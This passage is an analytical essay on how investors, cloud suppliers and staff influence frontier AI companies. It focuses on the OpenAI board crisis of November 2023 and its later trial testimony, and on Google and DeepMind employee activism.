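Cloud companies have additional power because they supply the computers. Amazon and Google both own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing capacity. A supplier could offer better terms, or put another customer's order first, without a say in who sits on the board. That power is limited because the suppliers have spent heavily and need customers. 宁明亮Seerning notes that the four largest cloud companies planned to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and AI chips in 2026, and that Amazon's capital spending was about to exceed its cash flow from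 operations.

Finally, investors can hire the staff. Microsoft's offer of jobs to OpenAI's employees in November 2023 made the threat in their letter much more credible. An investor with no vote can therefore help to defeat a board by making it easier for employees to leave. Offering jobs to only a chosen few, however, gives employees opposing interests instead of uniting them as an offer to everyone does. In a reverse acquihire, for example, a large company hires a smaller one's leaders and best researchers without buying the company. 宁明亮Seerning warns that ordinary employees' stock options may then become worthless.

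Investors who dislike what a company is doing may also sell their shares instead of complaining. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* quotes Hirschman on this "Wall Street rule". He thought that easy selling discourages all but the most committed stockholders from speaking up. This probably describes most of Anthropic's public investors, who have few useful votes anyway. It fits Amazon less well, because a holder that large cannot sell quickly without pushing the price down.

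Investors do not always want less caution. The OpenAI investor whom Curi quoted thought chief executives had to take safety seriously to keep their best researchers. If that is right, spending on safety is partly a cost of keeping staff, and an investor who cares only about money should support it. But this holds only if those researchers care about safety and the company continues to need them. The company would also have a reason to merely appear careful to its researchers, since that may cost less than taking real precautions.

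### Managers and workers as allies

Staff and managers often take the same side when an outsider threatens to take control of their company, even though they usually bargain against each other over pay. Pagano and Volpin (2005) offer an economic model of why in *Managers, Workers, and Corporate Control*. In the model, a manager enjoys running a company but owns little of it, and an investor, called a raider, might buy control and replace the manager.

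The manager can get workers to make an effort either by supervising them closely or by paying them so well that they do not want to risk their jobs. In the model, workers make the effort if

q(w − w₀) ≥ c

where q is the chance of catching someone who shirks, w is the wage, w₀ is what the worker could earn elsewhere and c is what the effort costs the worker. With less supervision q falls, so the wage has to rise.

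Close supervision saves the company δ in wages but deprives the manager of a quiet life, which is worth b to them. A manager who owns a fraction β of the shares receives only βδ of the saving, and so supervises closely only if βδ is at least b. Suppose the saving is $100 million, the manager owns 1 per cent and the quiet life is worth $3 million. The manager would gain $1 million by being strict and lose $3 million, so pay stays high and the other stockholders bear most of the cost. A raider who owned 85 per cent would receive $85 million of the saving and would cut pay. Workers therefore prefer the manager, whom they can trust to stay generous because it is in the manager's own interest.

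Workers who own shares can resist a takeover by refusing to sell them. A Delaware law of 1987 strengthened this defence. A bidder who passes 15 per cent of a company's stock has to wait three years to complete a takeover, unless the bidder acquires 85 per cent or wins certain approvals from the board or other stockholders. Staff who own more than 15 per cent can therefore keep a bidder from reaching 85 per cent. Suppose the company's stock is worth $1 billion and staff own a fifth of it. They would want $300 million for their shares, to cover the $200 million the stock is worth and the $100 million in wages they would lose. After the takeover and the pay cuts, those shares would be worth only $220 million, so the bidder would overpay by $80 million. A bidder who already owned 10 per cent would gain just $10 million on that holding and would do better not to bid. Polaroid was the first company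 to use a staff share plan in this way, against a hostile bid from Shamrock Holdings.

Workers who own no shares can still protest. When the German steelmaker Krupp-Hoesch announced a hostile bid for Thyssen in March 1997, Thyssen's managers said it threatened thousands of jobs. Within two weeks, politicians, unions and the media had joined the protest. Krupp withdrew the bid and later negotiated a friendly deal.

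Later evidence supports part of the model. *Employee-Manager Alliances and Shareholder Returns from Acquisitions* reports that when employees have substantial voting rights, managers are harder to remove and can make acquisitions that destroy value. Employees support managers only in exchange for good treatment.

The model fits some features of an AI company. Staff are well paid, much of the pay is stock, and chief executives may own a small fraction of the company. Altman told US senators in May 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI. Each Anthropic co-founder's shares are worth billions, but probably amount to only 1 or 2 per cent of the company. A letter threatening mass resignation is also a form of the protest that Pagano and Volpin describe, because it makes removing the chief executive more damaging to the company and requires little of each signatory.

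Other features of the theory fit AI companies badly. No raider can buy control of OpenAI or Anthropic on the stock market, given who appoints their directors. The outsiders who threatened OpenAI's staff in 2023 were directors with no plan to cut wages, but employees had reason to oppose them because Sam Altman's dismissal put the value of their shares at risk. AI companies pay well mainly because rivals are bidding for the same people, not because their managers want a quiet life or loyal allies. The alliance between staff and management may be a side effect of that competition, but it could still work against an independent board.

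Pagano and Volpin also point out that the alliance can break if the firm's survival is in doubt, since workers might then support an outsider who offered more secure jobs. In 2023 OpenAI's survival was in doubt and Microsoft offered its staff secure jobs, but it also offered one to Altman, so staff did not have to choose between Microsoft and their chief executive. If Microsoft had wanted the researchers without Altman, fewer employees might have signed the letter.

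### Why mixed interests make decisions costly

Staff may join an alliance against a common threat and still be unable to govern a company together. *Ownership and Organizational Form* (Hansmann, 2006) treats a firm's owners as the people who both control it and receive its profits. They are nearly always people who already deal with the firm, such as investors, workers, suppliers or customers. Hansmann argues that ownership tends to go to whichever group keeps the total of two costs lowest. One is the cost of dealing with everyone who is not an owner, including the risk that the firm exploits them. The other is the cost of ownership itself, which includes supervising managers and making decisions as a group.

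When owners want different things, they have to inform themselves, argue and form coalitions to reach a decision, and the result may still favour whoever controls the agenda. Hansmann finds that firms with more than a few owners try hard to avoid such conflicts. Farmers' marketing cooperatives typically handle a single crop, although handling several would spread their risk. Some leading law firms used to divide profits among partners strictly by age, which prevented arguments over shares but removed any financial reward for working harder. Employee-owned firms generally belong to people who do very similar jobs, such as bus drivers or senior lawyers.

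The staff of a frontier developer have differing interests. They include researchers with very large stock grants, recent hires with nothing vested, salespeople whose bonuses may depend on the next release, and safety researchers whose job is to find reasons to delay it. On Hansmann's argument, they would find it hard to agree on a safety policy or on instructions for an employee director. Majority voting would tend to produce the policy that the middle voter prefers. At a company that has grown as fast as Anthropic, that voter is probably a recent hire rather than one of the early employees who came from the AI safety community.

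Incentives also weaken as a firm grows, because each of N worker-owners receives on average only 1/N of the return to their own extra effort. At a company with 5,000 staff, an employee who spent a month studying its safety evaluations to vote well would do all of that work and receive a tiny share of the benefit.

This helps explain how OpenAI's staff could be nearly unanimous in 2023 without being able to run the company. Signing their letter was a yes-or-no decision, made under a deadline, when almost all of them stood to lose from a collapse. Employees who agreed about Altman disagree about how much testing is enough, and that question comes up every few months.

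Hansmann's theory is less helpful on what kind of ownership would be safest, because it counts only the costs of people who deal with the firm. An arrangement can be efficient in Hansmann's sense and still fail to protect someone who is harmed by a dangerous model but never bought anything from the company that made it. Hansmann's account of nonprofits is more relevant. Nonprofits suit cases where customers or donors cannot tell what they are getting, because a firm with no owners has less reason to cheat them. The public cannot easily tell how safe a model is either, which is a reason to keep control away from people who profit from its release, although nobody with money at stake would then be watching the managers.

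### Knowledge, mission and sacrifice

The theories so far, which suggest that staff are unreliable guardians of safety, leave out much of what makes staff useful. Hansmann expects employees to be good monitors of management, since they understand the business, see managers at work every day, and depend on the firm's success. A researcher who ran a failed safety test knows where the problem lies, whereas investors who see the share price fall may learn only that something is wrong. Employees rarely own large firms despite this advantage, so Hansmann concludes that it does not determine who should own them. Employees' knowledge of the firm could still determine whom a board should hear from.

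Some staff also joined because of the mission. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community and that many were effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good. Even recruiters who can offer millions find that money is sometimes not enough, and that a candidate's belief in the company's mission and team can be decisive. The journalist Garrison Lovely recounts in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in 2014, although Facebook would have paid them twice as much. Google had agreed to an independent ethics board and Facebook had not.

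Some people accept large losses. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over safety in September 2026, two months before the company went public. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn had continued to speak out on safety while employed there, despite the risk to their jobs. The worked example cannot explain these choices because it includes only money.

But staff who leave on principle are no longer there to object to the next decision, so those who remain may be less worried on average. Money can also weaken a dispute without changing anyone's mind. In 2017 DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google, partly because they worried about how Google would use their inventions. Google raised the pay and stock awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed.

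Employees who believe in the mission do not always favour caution either. An employee who thinks the world is safer if their company wins may sincerely oppose a delay. Anthropic describes its strategy as a "race to the top", in which it shows that a careful company can succeed commercially. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers Adler knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Sincere, well-informed people therefore disagree, so a board cannot settle the matter by asking which of them believe in the mission.

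### Has staff leverage peaked?

Lovely thinks AI researchers have about as much power now as they will ever have. They are almost irreplaceable, which is why companies pay them so much. But they are trying to build AI systems that can do AI research, and if they succeed, their employers can replace them with those systems. Researchers would then lose their influence before most other workers did. Lovely concludes that researchers should use their influence now, and sees the vote by DeepMind's British staff to unionise as a sign that some have begun to do so.

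The direction of the argument seems right. A walkout threatens a company because work stops, and the more AI can do, the longer the company can hold out. Employees' leverage would start to fall well before AI could replace everyone. If AI systems could keep products and experiments running for three months, managers would have that long to hire, negotiate, or wait for the strikers to change their minds. Investors would also have less reason to treat safety as a way of keeping researchers.

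The timing is much less certain. Lovely wrote in 2026, amid growing talk that AI research would be fully automated within the year, but expected it to take longer. Partial automation was already under way. Lovely mentions follow-up research in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that AI tools were speeding up software developers significantly.

The available figures suggest that AI has not yet made researchers much easier to replace. If it had, companies might be expected to bid less for them. Average pay and stock at OpenAI's British arm rose from £1.1 million in 2024 to £2.3 million in 2025, and Anthropic's pool of researchers grew by about 150 per cent on the count that 宁明亮Seerning cites. On the same count, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, so researchers still had other places to go.

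These figures are consistent with Lovely's argument, because pay should be high at a peak. AI tools could also make the researchers who direct them more valuable for a while before replacing them. Pay could also fall for reasons unrelated to automation. 宁明亮Seerning argues that the pay premium comes from holding whatever job is currently the bottleneck, not from the person who holds it, and that it lasts only while buyers have the cash. If the cloud companies cut their spending or found it harder to borrow, researchers could lose bargaining power even if machines still couldn't do their work.

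Automation may also weaken some kinds of pressure sooner than others. Suppose that a team of 100 shrinks to 10 people who supervise AI systems. Each of the 10 may be harder to lose, so an individual threat to resign could become stronger. But a letter with hundreds of signatures would become impossible, and so would the protection that co-signers give one another. Managers would also find it easier to satisfy 10 people with money. Safety oversight would suffer too, because fewer humans would see the test results, and a board that relies on staff to report problems would have fewer people to hear from.

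Lovely's own evidence suggests that researchers can have leverage without using it. Protests and open letters at Google failed to stop the company's military contracts in 2026, when its researchers were supposedly near the height of their power. Signing those letters did not commit anyone to leave. DeepMind's union organisers have instead considered "research strikes", in which staff would hold back work that significantly improves products such as Gemini, Google's AI model, but continue making minor updates so that managers would not notice. Such a strike would let researchers use their scarcity as leverage without giving up their jobs or unvested stock, but it would work only while the company needed them, rather than an AI system, to make the improvements.

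## The November 2023 letter that replaced OpenAI's board

The letter OpenAI's employees sent on Monday 20 November 2023 changed the company's board unusually quickly. By late Tuesday, the directors had agreed to take Sam Altman back as chief executive, and most of them had agreed to leave.

Much of the evidence about those days comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, filed in 2024. He sued Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit's mission. Former OpenAI directors and executives and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified about the crisis at the trial in spring 2026. Few of these witnesses were neutral. Microsoft was a defendant, and Ilya Sutskever, who voted to dismiss Altman and then changed sides, still owned a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters'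 *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

### How four directors came to remove Altman

The board of OpenAI's nonprofit governed the whole organisation in 2023, and by November it had six members. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman; Brockman, who chaired the board; and Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. None of these outside directors held equity in OpenAI, as OpenAI (2023) noted when announcing Altman's departure.

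The bylaws let a majority of the board remove any director without warning or a formal meeting. Three other directors had left earlier that year, reducing the board from nine members to six and the votes needed to remove Altman from five to four. The three outsiders therefore needed one insider to join them.

Sutskever was that insider. In sworn pretrial testimony on 1 October 2025, recorded in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He had thought it impossible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The outside directors, probably through D'Angelo, asked him for supporting screenshots, and he wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo only to the three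 outside directors, in a disappearing email, because he expected Altman to shut down the discussions if he learned of them.

Sutskever, an employee with a board seat, therefore supplied both the evidence and the deciding vote. Without him and Murati, the outside directors might not have known enough to use their legal power to act.

Relations on the board were already bad. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembers it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever discussed with Altman whether to ask her to leave the board, and at one point supported the idea.

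### Five days

On Friday 17 November the board announced that Altman was leaving. It had concluded that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job. The statement gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman from the board but expected him to remain an employee. He resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed him.

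Over the weekend the remaining directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other first. He recalled that he was very unhappy about the idea and that Toner seemed to support it more than the other directors did. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks soon ended.

OpenAI's executives were meanwhile pressing for Altman's return. In one meeting they told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without him, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Her answer can be defended, since a charity set up to make AI benefit everyone could in principle serve that mission by closing. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, though he did not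 think November 2023 was one of them. But an employee who heard the remark second-hand could easily conclude that the board did not care whether the company survived.

Altman came to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate. The directors decided against reinstating him and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Altman decided that evening to join Microsoft, according to a message from him that Nadella published two days later in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023).

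Sutskever signed the staff letter, which appeared on Monday morning, and posted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner held out through Monday but agreed to a settlement on Tuesday.

### What the signatories asked for and got

In the full text that Neowin reproduced, the signatories mostly complained about how the directors had behaved. They wrote that the board had never provided written evidence for its allegations, despite many requests, and had negotiated in bad faith. They objected to the replacement of Murati and to the remark about destroying the company. They did not say that the accusation against Altman was false or ask for any change in how the board oversaw safety. They mentioned safety only to say that OpenAI's work on it shaped global norms.

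Much of the letter describes what "the leadership team" suggested to the directors and how the directors responded. Most signatories cannot have been in those meetings, so they must have relied on the executives' account.

The signatories also left themselves the option of staying. They first wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman at Microsoft, and only later in the letter that they would "take this step imminently" unless the board met their demands.

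| Demand | Result |
|---|---|
| All current directors resign | Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left; D'Angelo stayed |
| Two outsiders become lead independent directors (the letter suggested Bret Taylor and Will Hurd) | Taylor became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined; Hurd did not |
| Altman returns | He became chief executive again, but had no board seat until March 2024 |
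| Brockman returns | He returned to management but not to the board |

The directors won some concessions too. One of them kept his seat, Altman and Brockman did not immediately get theirs back, and Altman accepted an independent review of what had happened. Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, was the staff's candidate, but he was also reportedly on a list that investors drew up over the weekend.

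The letter had nearly 500 signatures when it became public, according to Neowin. Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* showed the total passing 650 by 11.45 a.m., 700 by 2.11 p.m. and 737 by 6.58 p.m., out of 770 employees. By the end of the day it had reached 747, the figure The Irish Times reported.

The first few hundred signatures are better evidence of what employees thought of the board than the last hundred, because the choice changed as the list grew. An employee who refused to sign when the total stood at 500 could expect up to 270 colleagues to remain if everyone on the list resigned. At 737, only 33 would have remained, too few to run OpenAI. By then, someone indifferent to Altman could reasonably have signed just because staying no longer meant having a job worth keeping.

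### Microsoft's offer

Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI but heard nothing about Altman's dismissal beforehand. Nadella testified that he feared employees would leave en masse and wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

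The American Bazaar reported from the trial that Microsoft's lawyers had a subsidiary ready within 24 hours, and that the company estimated it would cost nearly $25 billion to hire Altman, his executives and many of OpenAI's staff while matching their salaries and equity. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) gives a figure of up to $29 billion. The lower figure averages about $32 million for each of OpenAI's 770 employees, although a few people with very large stakes would have received much of it.

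Toner told the court that the offer "changed the calculus for us". She said it "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" to leave together, and so gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*. Nadella denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman. Both accounts can be true, because the offer put pressure on the board without any demand from Microsoft. Every employee now had somewhere to go with their colleagues and chief executive, so the board had to assume that they might leave.

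Nobody can know how many signatories would have left. Altman told staff after his return that OpenAI had not lost a single employee, so the signatories never had to carry out their threat. Moving several hundred people to a new subsidiary would have been slow, and some might have preferred Google, Anthropic or a start-up. But the directors had little reason to test the threat, since losing even half the staff could have ruined the company.

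### The share sale, the board's silence and pressure among colleagues

Employees were also waiting for a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Jones (2023), in *Satya Nadella added $63 billion in market value for Microsoft*, described OpenAI on the Monday as looking like an empty shell and treated the sale as almost certain to fall through. Thrive Capital, which was leading the sale, was among the investors seeking Altman's return and reportedly went ahead with it after he was back.

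The directors made their position worse by saying so little. Shear, whom they had just appointed, threatened to resign unless they showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Nadella could not get a clear answer from them either and supposed there had been "some jealousies". Employees deciding whether to sign had heard one sentence about candour from the board, but days of appeals from managers they knew.

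The directors had evidence in Sutskever's memo, but they may have withheld it partly to protect the people who supplied it. Publishing the memo's screenshots would probably have exposed Murati as the main source, and by then she was leading the effort to bring Altman back. Legal risk may also have deterred them. Secrecy had helped the directors remove Altman, but it also left them unable to defend the decision.

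Colleagues also pressured one another. The Guardian reported that large numbers of OpenAI employees posted the same sentence, "OpenAI is nothing without its people". One researcher said that everyone at the company was united and that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California, former director McCauley testified that the board heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Toner said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman.

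Some people signed despite considerable personal risk. Search Engine Journal reproduced a post from an employee on an H-1B visa, which ties a foreign worker's right to stay in the United States to an employer. The employee was moving their family to the country and said that many colleagues in a similar position had also signed. They may have signed out of conviction, or because the Microsoft offer made signing feel safe. The employee was confident that "we will be taken care of".

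### Which motives are on record

Sutskever has explained his change of mind more fully than any other signatory. *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman* (Hemmadi, 2026) quotes his testimony that without his support for Altman's return "the company would be destroyed". At the trial, he still said that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe artificial general intelligence.

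Musk's lawyer asked Sutskever whether he had worried, on the Saturday after the dismissal, about losing his equity. Sutskever said he had not, and his own lawyer then instructed him not to say what it had been worth. He later told the court that his stake was worth about $5 billion in November 2025. That much money might influence someone without their noticing, but his testimony is enough to explain his change of sides without it. The prospect of a merger with Anthropic, which he strongly opposed, could also have made the board's side less attractive.

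In the message that Nadella published, Altman wrote that everything he had done was meant to keep "this team and its mission together". This stated loyalty to the organisation is consistent with wanting his job back, since both motives would have led him to the same actions.

The other signatories' financial motives are an inference. They owned shares, and Altman's dismissal endangered an imminent share sale, so they had a reason to sign regardless of his merits. But they also had reason to be angry at the directors, who had dismissed a popular chief executive without explanation, appointed two replacements in three days, and seemed willing to let the company fail. A signature doesn't show which motive led someone to sign. Microsoft's readiness to match their equity also complicates the financial explanation, since staff who moved there might not have lost much. However, the signatories mentioned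 only that Microsoft had assured them of positions, so many of them may not have known that it would match their equity.

### The review and the replacement board

The settlement left Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo as the only directors, with the job of building a larger board. The Decoder reported at the end of November that OpenAI planned to refuse seats to the investors Microsoft, Thrive Capital and Khosla Ventures. Microsoft was instead a board observer until July 2024.

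Microsoft also had informal influence over who joined the board. In November 2023, Nadella and two other Microsoft executives texted with Altman about candidates. After the court released the names, GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’* reported that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had given a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella testified that he opposed Greene and the investor Bing Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who later joined.

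California Insider describes these messages as vetoes. Nadella told the court that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion and that the board was free to ignore it, according to GeekWire. He was formally right, but Altman, the chief executive whom the new board would supervise, was among those discussing its membership with OpenAI's largest investor. That is an odd way to choose independent directors, even if every candidate was well qualified.

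Taylor and Summers oversaw the review and hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. The lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024, which contained something for each side:

- The board's public statement of 17 November had accurately described its decision and its reasons.
- The cause was a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board. Product safety, the pace of development and OpenAI's finances were not the reason.
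- The directors had expected to ease management problems and did not foresee that they would destabilise the company.
- They had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, completing a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.
- They had acted within their discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

The last finding sets an unusual standard, because a board can dismiss a chief executive it has lost confidence in without proving that it was obliged to. WilmerHale accepted that the directors had lost confidence in Altman. The finding shows that another board could reasonably have kept him, but not that this one was wrong to dismiss him.

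Taylor announced that the new directors had "unanimously concluded that Sam and Greg are the right leaders for OpenAI". Altman rejoined the board, and three outside directors joined it: Desmond-Hellmann; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart.

The review had limits as an independent check. Taylor and Summers joined the board through the settlement that reinstated Altman, so a finding that he should have stayed out would have undermined their appointment. Sutskever knew of no reason to doubt their independence, but said he was too removed from the inquiry to judge it. The public saw only a summary. The New Yorker reported in 2026 that many employees and executives had expected a written report.

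### Did the staff save OpenAI from its board?

The case for the staff rests largely on how badly the directors prepared. Sutskever, one of the directors at the time, called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Under questioning from OpenAI's lawyer, he admitted that he had not checked several claims in his memo with the people involved. He had written that Altman was pushed out of the start-up investor Y Combinator for similar behaviour, based on Murati's account of a conversation with another executive. He never asked that executive about it. He said he had since learned that "secondhand knowledge is an invitation for further investigation". He had also suggested in the memo that the directors talk to particular colleagues, but he did not know whether anyone did.

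The directors also misjudged the people they depended on. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Nadella called the episode "amateur city". The board dismissed its chief executive without telling its largest investor, then changed the replacement within two days. This gave staff good grounds for doubting its competence, even if its original complaint was sound.

Still, the claim that staff prevented OpenAI's destruction is partly circular. By Monday evening, the main danger to the company was its own employees' threat to leave. Sutskever changed sides after he saw that threat and Microsoft's offer. The claim is stronger for the days before the letter, when Brockman and several senior researchers had resigned and dozens of others were announcing they would follow. OpenAI was in trouble before most people signed, though probably not in danger of losing nearly everyone.

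People who think the episode weakened safety oversight emphasize what the board was trying to do. McCauley joined the board in 2018 believing OpenAI's nonprofit was "structured to resist pressure from investors". That structure worked only if the chief executive kept the board informed, and by 2023 she had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She described complaints of three kinds: Altman's resistance to oversight, lies, and concerns that senior leaders had raised.

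Murati's testimony supports part of this. She told lawyers that Altman had wrongly assured her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. She said no when asked whether he had been telling the truth, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. She also said he told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Her evidence carries particular weight because she had campaigned for Altman's return, although she was running a rival AI company when she testified.

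The incident also shows why WilmerHale's distinction between trust and safety may be too sharp. Although the directors did not dismiss Altman over the danger of a particular product, they learned about safety mainly from the company's managers, and a board that cannot believe its chief executive cannot tell whether a safety review has taken place. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a board should not tolerate a chief executive who released a model without review and misled others about it, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he was assuming facts that Musk's lawyers still had to prove. One of those facts is uncertain. Sutskever said he did not know whether the model in question, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review.

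The events after the settlement are weaker evidence. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified as a witness for Musk that she worried at the time because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. OpenAI later dissolved her team and another that worked on keeping advanced AI under human control, and she left. Fortune (2023) had predicted something like this the day after the settlement, writing that "the money won" and that OpenAI would move further from its safety-first roots. But commercial pressure on OpenAI was growing anyway, and the old board might not have saved either team.

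The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), and Musk said he would appeal. His claims concerned the use of charitable assets, so jurors did not have to decide whether the directors of 2023 were right to dismiss Altman or whether staff were right to resist.

Both criticisms can be true. The board had a serious reason to act but did so carelessly, and the staff used a fair complaint about the process to reverse the decision. Better preparation would probably have given the board a reasonable chance of success, which it lacked, though a chief executive with that much support would still have been hard to remove. If the directors had interviewed the witnesses, warned Microsoft and published some evidence on the Friday, they might have kept Sutskever and Murati on their side, and perhaps a few hundred employees. Microsoft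 would then have had less reason to prepare for OpenAI's collapse. But telling Microsoft could have alerted Altman, and employees would still have had shares to sell and rivals eager to hire them.

### The old and new boards against the four tests

The old board was poorly informed about OpenAI until two executives decided to help it, and even then it did not check what they told it. In March 2024 the new board set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, and created more committees. These are improvements because they let staff report a problem without finding a sympathetic director. They may not help much with complaints about the chief executive, because an employee considering one would know that Altman returned within days after the old board removed him on such evidence, and that nearly all their colleagues had taken his side.

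The old board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive but could not make the decision last. WilmerHale confirmed that the power was genuine, and the new directors had it too, but they also knew that staff and Microsoft might defeat them if they used it. A chief executive who knows this has less to fear from a board's disapproval. Smaller interventions, such as delaying a release, might provoke less resistance because they leave the chief executive in place. The Safety and Security Committee's later power to halt a release could therefore be easier to use than the power to dismiss Altman was.

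The three outside directors of 2023 had less personal stake in the company than most directors, because they held no shares that a collapse could make worthless. OpenAI's lawyer questioned Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation linked to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Those questions do not establish that Toner favoured Anthropic for personal reasons, but her support for the merger made them harder to dismiss. In March 2024, the new board had only one executive among its seven members, compared with three of six before, and OpenAI strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy that month. However, that executive was Altman, and he and Microsoft had both taken part in discussions about who should join him on the board.

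The old board lasted five days after it dismissed Altman. The new board has lasted longer, though Summers resigned in November 2025 after the release of his emails with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The new board has not tried to dismiss Altman, so it is unclear whether staff would accept that decision.

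## Google and DeepMind: from a demanded board seat to a union ballot

Google's staff asked unsuccessfully for a board seat five years before OpenAI's staff, who had not asked for one, replaced most of their company's board.

### The walkout and the employee seat

On 1 November 2018 about 20,000 Google employees walked out of offices around the world. The New York Times had reported that Google gave a $90 million exit package to an executive accused of sexual misconduct, who denied the accusation. The organisers' demands included an employee representative on the board.

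Within a week Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, stopped requiring staff to take claims of sexual harassment and assault to private arbitration instead of court. A few months later the company extended the change to all employee disputes. It never created the board seat. Two of the organisers, Claire Stapleton and Meredith Whittaker, accused Google of retaliating against them, which it denied. Both had left by the end of 2019.

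An employee director would have had one vote among about a dozen, so the seat would have been useful mainly for getting information to the board. Managers would have found it harder to keep a complaint about a senior executive from the board if one director talked to staff every day. But that director would have owed duties to the corporation rather than to colleagues.

Some stockholders took up the idea, and proposals for an employee director went to a vote at Alphabet's annual meetings in 2019 and 2022. Both failed. They had almost no chance of passing, because Google's two founders hold a majority of the votes. The founders' majority also makes it hard to tell how much support the proposals had among other stockholders. If the founders cast 51 per cent of the votes against a proposal and everyone else split evenly, it would get only 24.5 per cent, even though half of the other votes supported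 it. The proposals were also advisory, so even a majority would not have created a seat.

### Two letters that got results

Google's staff had more success with narrower demands. In spring 2018 about 4,000 of them signed a letter to Pichai against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. They wanted Google to cancel its contract and adopt a policy of never building technology for war. In *The Tech Workers Building A.I. are Scared of It, Too* (2026), the law professor Kate Andrias recounts that employees also asked pointed questions at company meetings and set up an online group to plan protests. Several employees resigned.

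In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles that ruled out weapons and any surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Few staff letters at any AI company have changed as much, though the signatories did not get everything they wanted. Google let the contract run to its end and remained free to do other military work.

In February 2025, less than seven years after adopting the principles, Google removed their commitments on weapons and surveillance. It didn't need the agreement of its staff or anyone outside the company.

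On 26 March 2019 Google announced an outside council of eight people to advise it on the ethics of AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They described her as hostile to transgender people, other LGBTQ people and immigrants. They pointed out that AI systems already worked badly for some of these groups, and argued that appointing her treated her views as a legitimate basis for decisions about them. On 4 April Google closed the whole council.

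The signatories had asked Google to remove one member, so the company's managers share responsibility for the result. They could have replaced James, or kept her and accepted the criticism. The loss to safety oversight was also small, because the council was due to meet four times that year and had no power to stop a product.

Staff pressure helped to end Google's outside ethics council before it had reviewed anything. The signatories reasonably argued that people who judge the ethics of a technology need the trust of those it might harm. But if employees can force out an adviser over their political views, the advisers who remain will tend to share the staff's politics and may hesitate to give unpopular advice. Google made this worse by choosing all eight members itself, with no agreed grounds for removing one. A council whose members had fixed terms might have survived the petition.

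### The Pentagon letter of April 2026

In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees wrote to Pichai, asking the company to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon. They feared the military would use Google's models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and thought refusing all such work was the only way to be sure it did not.

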